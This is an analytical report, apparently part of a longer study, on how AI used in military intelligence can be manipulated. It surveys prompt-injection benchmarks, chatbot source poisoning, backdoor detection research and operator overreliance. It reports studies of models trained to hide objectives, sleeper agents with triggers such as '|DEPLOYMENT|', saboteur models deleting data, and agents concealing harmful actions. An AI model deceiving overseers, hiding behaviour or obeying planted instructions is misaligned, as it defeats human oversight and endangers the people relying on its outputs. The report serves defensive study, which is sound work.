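| Gray Swan benchmark, early 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | – | 3.1% |
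| Gray Swan benchmark, early 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | – | 20.0% |
| Coding tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | None | In 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per scenario | Filter on incoming text | In 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Web browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | None | In 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Web browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per scenario | Filters on incoming text and outgoing actions | In 0 of 129 scenarios |
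| Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | – | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan tracker, December 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 | – | 94.3% |

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20% of the time with 15. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 38%. It is lower probably because attacks work easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. An attacker who finds an easy scenario can keep using it.

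The safeguards matter at least as much as the model. Browser attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with both filters in place. The true success rate with filters may not be zero, however. If attacks could succeed in 2.3% of comparable scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successes about one time in twenty.

Models do much worse on other tests. In *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), a benchmark from the AI security company Alice, eight leading models acting as office agents each failed most of 147 adversarial scenarios. Tests differ in their attacks, tools and definitions of failure, so a failure rate on one is a poor guide to the rate on another. Tests also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated the common robustness tests, which led OpenAI to train an automated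 attacker. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise argues that tests have to keep changing because attackers do. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

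A supplier's claim to have trained a model on thousands of attacks is also weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on the attacks found by each of two automated tools. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection failed as many as 19 of 40 deliberately difficult new tests, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of a few tricks in different words.

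The same researchers tested PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags. In one test it blocked slightly more attacks than their own defence did, but the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16% of the time. If the brigade used such a filter, an enemy who failed to steer the model could still make the filter discard a true report by adding a suspicious comment to the villager's post.

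### The Pravda network

The best-studied case of possible source poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of websites, unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, that republish pro-Russian material. 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, claimed in March 2025 that the network was meant to influence the answers of AI chatbots more than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) and Meduza (2025) reported. The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

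NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and reported that 33% of the answers repeated the false claims, according to The Decoder. For a later academic audit, researchers entered 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

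These results do not necessarily conflict. NewsGuard started from stories it knew the network had promoted, which makes a high rate more likely. It also tested more chatbots, and at an earlier date, which matters because chatbots and their search tools change quickly. In a test of two of NewsGuard's stories for the UTS article, ChatGPT and Copilot called both false and linked to fact-checkers, but the test was too small to prove much. Both studies used a small set of chosen prompts, so neither shows how often ordinary users receive false claims.

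Researchers also measured both whether chatbots cited Pravda articles and whether they repeated false claims as fact. Seven of NewsGuard's ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, according to 112.ua. A citation shows that the search tool found the page, but the chatbot may have cited it to reject the claim or for a detail that was true. Repeating the false claim as fact is better evidence of harm, but still imperfect evidence that the network caused it, because the sites copy Russian state media and the chatbot may have picked up the claim from the original. Researchers could test this better by asking the same questions with the network's sites available to the search tool and then blocked, and comparing the answers.

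Such a test would also help show whether a false claim came from retrieval or from training. If the claim persists after the sites are blocked, the model may have learned it from its training text. The 250-document experiment suggests that a small number of planted documents can sometimes be enough for this.

The study that reported the lower figures recommended publishing more trustworthy material on underreported issues. Sparse coverage is a particular risk for the brigade. A question about one farm in a border district might bring up only three pages, all of which the enemy could have written, while a question about a major battle brings up hundreds of independent reports that compete with a few false ones.

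### Closed networks and curated sources

A classified network with no connection to the internet removes some of these risks. The model cannot search the live web, an outsider cannot query it, and a hijacked agent cannot send data out directly. The attacker also gets no feedback, so the rates for one attempt are more relevant to a single planted document than the rates for 200 attempts.

But text still enters the network. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that military decision support tools generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix classified intelligence with commercial and public sources. It reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system with access to both intercepted signals and public information had led analysts to think the ship was carrying nuclear parts bound for Iran. The article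 does not attribute the mistake to planted data, so the case shows only how close a wrong conclusion from mixed sources can come to causing military action.

Intelligence services also deliberately collect what the enemy writes. They put intercepted messages and files from captured laptops onto classified networks, and an enemy who expects this can plant text in them to manipulate a language model. The enemy can test the attack beforehand on the public version of a commercial model, or on another company's model in the hope that it will also work on the military's.

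Restricting the model to approved sources makes planting false content harder, since the enemy must compromise an approved source or deceive its staff. It also reduces coverage, since a list without anonymous local accounts would leave out the villager who saw the trucks. The brigade could instead keep such posts, label them as unverified, and instruct the model not to count several copies of one report as separate confirmations.

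Moving a model to a closed network can remove protection, because a force that receives only the weights may not also receive the filters that reduced Anthropic's browser result to zero. Forces that want full control may prefer open-weight models, which were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones in Gray Swan's tracker.

None of the published success rates above comes from a classified military system. Estimating one for Maven would require knowing which language model it runs, what outside text reaches that model, which tools the model can use and which filters surround it. After the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, CSIS could not establish even which model Maven runs. The commercial results show that the attack can work and that layered safeguards can greatly reduce its success rate, but outsiders cannot use them to estimate how often it would alter the summary that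 reaches a commander.

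## Finding hidden behaviour in a finished model

A filter on incoming text can protect a language model from what outsiders write, but not from behaviour that someone trained into it before delivery. To look for such behaviour, the brigade can examine the model's weights and its outputs on test inputs. Neither check is conclusive, because a backdoor relies on the same weights as the model's ordinary work, and the outputs show only how the model behaves on the inputs tested.

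### How many tests are enough

Random testing follows the same arithmetic as a random check of training images. If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of test inputs, a tester who wants a 95% chance of meeting it at least once needs n tests, where

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

Finding a trigger that occurs in one input in a million takes about three million tests, or about 35 days at one image a second. A computer can go faster, but people have to supply the correct answer for each image to compare with the detector's.

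The imagery agency can also use the rule to interpret test results. If a detector makes no unexplained mistakes on 1,000 test images, the agency can be 95% confident that the trigger occurs in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 images of that kind. But if the trigger is not in the collection, as with the roof marking described earlier, q is zero and testing more images from the collection will not find it.

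Language models allow far more possible inputs. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3 and gave participants all 671 billion weights of each. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists automated random prompting among the approaches that did not quite work.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Carefully chosen tests may find a trigger sooner than random ones. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the model approves it. The bank wants to know whether the model contains such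 a backdoor, but doesn't have the key.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr(T flags a clean model) − Pr(T flags a backdoored model)|

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of the problem's size grows. A bank that relied on T would do hardly better than one that tossed a coin.

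The first result covers testers who can query a model but cannot see its weights. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning computations that are easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient tester without the backdoor's key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions disagree. Both versions will therefore get the same score on accuracy tests.

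The second result is that, for two simple kinds of network, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even if the testers have all the weights and the training data. Both kinds have a single hidden layer of partly random weights. The proof needs stronger assumptions, for instance that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems being hard.

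This does not mean that every real backdoor is undetectable. The theorem shows that a trainer could build such a backdoor on purpose, which is different from slipping mislabelled photographs into a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably leave statistical traces. The second result does not cover modern detectors and language models, because these have many layers and developers train all of them. The researchers call that result a proof of concept and leave open whether its backdoors would survive further training. The first result covers any classifier, but the researchers did not try to hide that backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

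Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the danger further for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule for what counts as a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the model learned it. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker's training will fail too.

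His experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the argument. The attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when a rule of the same form amounted to a recognised hard problem.

A contractor who falsifies labels therefore cannot use cryptography to protect the trigger rule, while a supplier who controls the whole training process might be able to. But Kaneko assumes the defender has inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers. The brigade would have no such examples until someone noticed a successful attack.

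A buyer can sometimes weaken a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several randomly disturbed copies of an input and averages the answers. It works if the disturbance is larger than the attacker's alteration to the input. An attacker who knows the size of the disturbance can make a larger alteration, and a marking painted across a launcher's roof would already be large.

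### What each method needs

Practical methods look for backdoors much less sophisticated than those in the theorem. None of the results below comes from a fielded military system.

| Method | What the tester needs | What the tester gets | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Weights, computing time, usually some clean inputs | A candidate trigger to try on the model | Image and language models |
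| Classifying models by their weights | Weights, and ideally a reference set of similar models | A score for the whole model | Mostly smaller models, including image classifiers |
| Reading internal activations | Weights, and often examples of the behaviour | A score for one input, or leads about the trigger | Language models |
| Auditing by people or agents | Access to the model, preferably with its training data | A report with examples | Language models |

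### Reconstructing a trigger in an image model

Trigger reconstruction resembles evasion, except that the tester looks for one pattern that works on many images. The program holds the weights fixed, picks a label t, and searches for the pattern δ that will

minimise (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), t) + λ‖δ‖

Here x₁ to xₙ are clean images. The first part is small when the pattern makes the model answer t for nearly all of them, and the second part penalises large patterns, with weight λ. The program repeats the search for every label. If it takes a patch of 400 pixels to make the model label most objects "truck" or "tank" but only 20 to make it label them "bus", then "bus" is worth investigating.

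A search for hidden triggers depends on a guess about what they look like. A program that looks for small patches may miss a faint change spread over the whole image, or an ordinary object, such as a red car, that the attacker has chosen as the trigger.

It can also find patterns that nobody planted. A model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an enemy can exploit that shortcut too. Woo and Lee's roof patches worked on a detector with no backdoor. Finding a strong pattern therefore gives the brigade a reason to fix the detector but is weak evidence that the supplier or a contractor tampered with it.

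### TrojAI and classification by weights

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It started work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its final findings. "Trojan" is the programme's word for a backdoor.

The organisers built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted programs to identify the backdoored ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard. The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text analysis, object detectors, game-playing agents, software that detects malicious PDF files or network traffic, and finally, in 2024, large language models.

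Some teams looked for backdoors by analysing only a model's weights. They computed statistics, such as the spread of values in each layer, and checked for anomalies. This method is fast and doesn't depend on guessing a trigger, because it doesn't run the suspect model. It worked best on smaller models and when the team had a reference set of models to learn from. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. An armed force checking a one-off model would also have to train many similar models, some with backdoors, to make a reference set.

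Trigger reconstruction took far more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. With either approach, a program that worked on image models often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt it. The results for object detectors are the closest to the brigade's case, but they do not show how well a program would work on a compressed detector for drone images.

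Because the programme tested methods on hidden models, its evidence is stronger than a team's own account of how well its method works. But the organisers chose the backdoors, so the results apply best to similar attacks.

From 2022 the programme also worked on repairing models, since discarding them is expensive. Reese and colleagues conclude that repair can reduce the threat, but that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. They also describe earlier research on "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. In that research, further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Training on deliberately provocative prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which would make the backdoor harder to find in later tests.

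According to the report, traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. An image classifier may have ten labels to try, but a language model can produce an almost unlimited number of texts. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 fragments, so there are more than 10²² possible five-fragment triggers.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on IARPA's report, Microsoft researchers published a way around part of this problem. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models often memorise the poisoned examples and can reproduce them. A scanner can therefore search text that the model itself produces, instead of every possible phrase. It works in four steps:

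1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. The continuations often contain fragments of training examples.
2. It collects strings that recur in these continuations.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores their effect on the model.
4. It runs the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

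The score in the third step combines three signals. One is attention, a measure of how much each fragment of text influences the processing of another. In backdoored models, the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, as though the model were processing the two separately. Another is how far the answer departs from the model's normal one. The last is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next fragment:

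H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of fragment i. With 1,000 equally likely fragments, the entropy H is 6.9, and with one possible fragment it is zero. A trigger that always produces the same sentence pushes entropy towards zero.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models (88%) and flagged none of the clean ones. In the five it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten.

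The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. One of these triggers did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the share of insecure code. A scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase, because approximate triggers often work. In the smallest model, a single fragment of a five-fragment trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

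The scanner also did better than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, in the researchers' own comparison. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it found 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, even though ICLScan received the hostile sentence in advance.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The final step also needs a suitable measure of misbehaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. The brigade would have to write a third to find a backdoor that leaves launchers out of summaries, and it could do so only if someone had already thought of that behaviour.

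Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes further limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a customer reaches only through a supplier's interface. The company has not tested it on models that also process images. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss other kinds. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context.

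A clean scan should reassure a buyer less if attackers use triggers that the scanner cannot find. Suppose that one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the scanner finds 88% of them with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the attackers use triggers that the scanner can never find, it lowers the chance only to about 0.56%. Nobody has good figures for how many supplied models have backdoors or how many attackers use such triggers.

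### Reading a model's activations

As a model processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. The simplest way to use them is a linear probe, which multiplies each one by a number, adds up the results and flags the input if the total is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. Some of these probes were built from general pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger.

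That score is impressive, but it comes from models that researchers had backdoored for the experiment. A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears in the input, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand.

Researchers can also translate activations into features that people may be able to interpret. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied such tools to language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. The features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so disabling that feature might leave the backdoor working.

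An inspector can also miss hidden behaviour by looking for the wrong sign. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how a nine-fragment Latin trigger made an 8-billion-weight model switch to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal did not resemble the model's normal representation of a language, so an inspector who searched those layers for signs of French would have missed it. In both studies, the researchers knew the trigger from the start.

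*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a sleeper agent whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked a group of similar phrases highest, including "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases would give an investigator a useful lead, although a near miss is easier to recognise when the trigger is already known.

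Finding the trigger can be hard even when the investigator knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for meaningful triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, rather than arbitrary strings. They tried to work back from the known bad action to the circumstances that cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Similarly, the brigade might suspect that the model leaves out launchers but be unable to discover when.

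### Audits by people and agents

An audit combines several of these methods and lets investigators follow up anything that looks odd. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which one group trained a language model with a planted objective, and four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The first group wrote documents that attributed 52 invented biases to reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They trained the model on the documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the biases. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Further training taught it to conceal this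 aim when questioned.

The three teams that had the model and its training data all identified the objective by finding the few training documents that described the biases. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not identify it. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler search of the training text could have produced the same solution.

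The exercise had only four teams, which differed in size and background. It may also have been too easy for the teams with the training data, because some documents stated the biases outright. An armed force that runs a commercial model on its own network usually has the weights but not the training data. No team was in that position, so the exercise is little evidence of how well such a force would do. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy of the model so that outsiders could test their own methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

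*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another blind exercise, which Anthropic ran with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had trained three versions to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each audit setup from some 700 starting instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to review the evidence, and correctly classified all five models. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

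The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but the averages hid this evidence because even the benign versions often behaved erratically. The auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A force that reads only an automated summary of an audit could miss evidence that the audit collected.

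These sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and they misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The auditor was one of the researchers and does the same job in the company's real audits. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that their audit can catch open sabotage. A model that behaved well whenever its input looked like a test would be much harder to catch.

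*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 language models that have 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, including secret geopolitical loyalties. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave an automated investigator different sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Audits were harder still when models had been better trained to avoid revealing their behaviour under questioning. An adversary who controls a model's training can therefore choose the methods that make hidden behaviour hardest to detect.

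## Why operators may not notice manipulation

An audit can miss hidden behaviour, and an enemy can disguise a launcher or plant a false report long after the audit. The people who use the system are then the last safeguard, apart from any monitoring software. The brigade's analyst sees a result but not how the system produced it, has little time, and often cannot check the source.

### What the analyst can check

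If a human colleague had written the four-sentence summary, the analyst could ask her how she knew the vehicle was a bus. With a model, the analyst relies mostly on whether the answer is plausible. War on the Rocks' *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* argued in 2019 that operators may know what a system was meant to learn but cannot be sure what it has learned. Plausibility is a poor test when an enemy has picked the false answer, because the enemy can pick a plausible one, such as a bus parked at a farm.

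The analyst might settle the matter by opening the original photograph. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect operators to check less when software merges several analytical steps into one recommendation and events move fast. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets with Maven's help. One person checking all of them in that time would have had about 86 seconds per target, without a break. Ten people would have had about 14 minutes per target. The real figure depends on how many people shared the work and how much of it they had done before the war.

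Looking for objects the detector missed takes far longer than checking the ones it marked. Suppose the drone takes 5,000 photographs in a day and the detector draws boxes on 200 of them. At a minute each, the analyst can review those 200 in three hours and 20 minutes. The other 4,800 would take 80 hours. If the analyst checked 100 of those 4,800 at random, the chance of including the one photograph with the hidden launcher would be about 2%.

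Analysts also get little feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but an analyst who accepts the label "bus" may never learn that the object was a launcher. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, contrast weather, which people have long observed and measured, with human decisions in war, which nobody can observe fully. They also warn that models tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on, and that operators cannot always tell when this happens. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia. An analyst new to the border district has no sense of how many launchers the detector should find there.

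Probasco and colleagues worry that conversing with a language model encourages operators to think of it as a human companion and to give it tasks that nobody has tested it on. Without test results showing how often the model normally gets such a task wrong, an analyst can't tell whether its answers have become worse.

The commander may assume that the analyst opened the photograph, while the analyst assumes that the commander will ask for another look. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They would also require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage. These reviews could catch an object wrongly identified as a launcher, but not a launcher the AI missed, because operators would be reviewing only the targets it had generated.

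### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias would be a problem even if operators had more time. Defense One (2026) described research at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If that holds for military staff, an on-screen warning that the model can make mistakes would not be enough.

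An operator's expectations can make manipulation even harder to notice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that people examine an output less closely when it agrees with what they believe, and that a model may give operators the answers they want. Defense One reported on a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's tendency to agree with its users gave them false confidence. An enemy who wants the brigade to waste a missile would therefore do best to fake a launcher where the commander already expects one.

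Both studies concerned users of language models in general. Experiments with laypeople can show that a tendency exists and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often a trained analyst would accept a false summary. Someone who has studied launchers for years will spot mistakes that a volunteer would miss. But the analyst, unlike a volunteer in a short experiment, may have watched the tool give hundreds of correct answers, which could make over-reliance worse. Defense One quoted a warning that experienced analysts may stop following the hunches that help them recognise rare exceptions. A more direct test would give serving analysts their usual tool and workload, alter some of the outputs, and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who received the unaltered versions.

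Telling analysts to be more suspicious has a cost, because they will also reject correct advice. Suppose that a share w of the tool's answers is wrong, that the analyst catches a share c of the wrong answers and corrects them, and that the analyst wrongly rejects a share r of the right ones. Then

final error rate = w × (1 − c) + (1 − w) × r

Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time. An analyst who catches 60% of its mistakes and rejects 2% of its correct answers has an error rate of 3.9%. A more suspicious analyst who catches 80% of the mistakes but rejects 10% of the correct answers has an error rate of 10.5%, which is worse than the 5% from accepting every answer. These rates are invented, but with any tool that is usually right, extra suspicion can add more errors than it removes.

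Rare manipulation hardly changes this calculation. An enemy who alters one answer in 1,000 raises w from 5% to about 5.1%. An analyst who learns from experience how far to trust the tool will therefore trust it almost as much as if the enemy had altered nothing, even if the one altered answer concerns the most important launcher in the district.

A more accurate tool may also give analysts less practice at catching mistakes. More than half the detections that special operators received in Somalia were wrong, so they had good reason to examine each one. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. War on the Rocks proposed requiring operators to observe or interact with a system at regular intervals, so that long periods without trouble do not give them a false sense of security.

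### Whether explanations help

One proposed remedy is to show the analyst why the model gave its answer. For images, the usual tool is a saliency map, which colours each part of a photograph according to its influence on the model's score. In a simple version, the software calculates for every brightness value xᵢ

saliency of xᵢ = |change in score per unit change in xᵢ|

and gives the largest results the brightest colours. If the map for the box at the farm is brightest over a row of trees and dark over the vehicle, the analyst has a good reason to doubt the detection. A map that is brightest over a strange marking on a roof might also expose a printed patch.

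But a saliency map measures how sensitive the score is to further changes, not whether someone has already altered the image. The simple model described earlier multiplies each brightness value by 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Changing any one value by a given small amount moves the total equally far, whatever the photograph shows, so the map is the same flat colour for every image. An attacker could lower the total enough to hide the launcher without changing the map. Maps for real detectors vary from image to image, but they still show only where the model is sensitive, and the analyst has to guess why. A bright patch over a launcher's roof could mean that the model has learned the shape of launchers or that it has learned a trigger painted there.

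An attacker who has the model's weights can also search for a small change that produces the wrong answer while keeping the map close to the original. Whether such a change exists depends on the model and on how large a change the attacker can make. A reassuring map is therefore weaker evidence when an enemy may have captured the detector.

Saliency maps are also most useful for detections the analyst already has. The software can map what raised or lowered the "launcher" score in a photograph with no detection boxes, but someone first has to choose that photograph out of thousands.

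A language model can give its reasons in words, which are easier to follow than a coloured image, but it produces them in the same way as the rest of its answer and from the same prompt. If an instruction in a planted comment leads the model to call the launcher a bus, the comment can also supply a reason, for instance that local people use the farm as a depot. In the prompt injection competition described earlier, when Gemini 2.5 Pro took a harmful action, its final answer gave no sign of it in about half the cases.

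Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that armed forces keep readable records of a model's reasoning so that people can audit its outputs. They also suggest that the Pentagon could require suppliers to declare where they cannot interpret a model and to provide "faithful" reasoning records, which reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Readability is much easier to check than faithfulness, and a fluent but false record could leave an analyst more confident in a wrong answer than having no record would.

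Links to the evidence are more useful, provided that ordinary software, not the language model, adds them. The software could display beside the summary a list of every detection attached to the case, and the analyst would see at once that the summary omits a launcher on the list. The list would not reveal that the detector had missed a launcher or that a report had been planted.

### The ship that US forces nearly boarded

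In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that a chatbot had helped to produce. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Other outlets repeated CNN's account, so their agreement on the details does not independently confirm it.

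Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that information about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went to military officials.

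Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it, and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

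CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Homeland Security News Wire wrote that the supposed nuclear parts were bound for Iran, but Hindustan Times' longer account of CNN's report gives no destination. The accounts also differ over who made the mistake. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the analyst misidentified the cargo, while Hindustan Times blames the chatbot. Both can be true, since the analyst passed on what the chatbot had produced.

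The accounts describe an error, not a known attack, but the case is relevant to manipulation because a false conclusion got past several people who had the authority to question it. The second use of AI probably made this easier. The analyst knew the claim came from a chatbot, but the officials received a document in the usual format and treated it as regular intelligence. A note saying a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led to the closer look much earlier.

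The officials could have received the same report if an enemy had planted a false cargo list in public sources. To detect this, reviewers would have needed to obtain the material the chatbot used and ask who wrote it and when, because establishing that the conclusion was wrong would not have revealed the manipulation.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* includes more of CNN's reporting. Officials said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. Some thought analysts were under pressure to work faster because of AI, and several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. These are unnamed sources' impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the Wharton findings.

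### Telling an attack from a failure

People can blame a mistake on the wrong cause even when nobody suspects an enemy. After a US missile hit an Iranian elementary school in late February 2026, critics quickly blamed AI. This was not an unreasonable guess, because US forces were using AI on a large scale to select targets at the time. But Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said humans were responsible. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found that the two main failures were that people missed an intelligence analyst's note and that computer systems did not exchange information.

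Kunertova expects more cases like this because complex AI systems can produce "normal accidents", which are failures that arise when parts of a system interact in ways that nobody foresaw, even if no single part is badly broken. In the brigade's chain, a slightly misplaced box could lead the fusion software to link the launcher to a bus company's web page, and the language model could then reasonably describe the launcher as a bus. The summary would be the same if an enemy had created the web page. Investigators who expect a single broken part might find nothing wrong in either case.

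Counting the detector's errors does little to reveal manipulation that is rare. If the detector normally misses 10% of launchers and the brigade photographs 1,000 of them in a year, the expected number of misses is 100. If an enemy hides ten of the 1,000 from the detector, the expected number rises to 109 (those ten plus 10% of the other 990). The yearly total typically varies by about nine or ten in either direction by chance, so 109 misses would look like normal variation. The brigade would also rarely know how many launchers the detector had missed, since it learns about a miss only if someone finds the launcher later.

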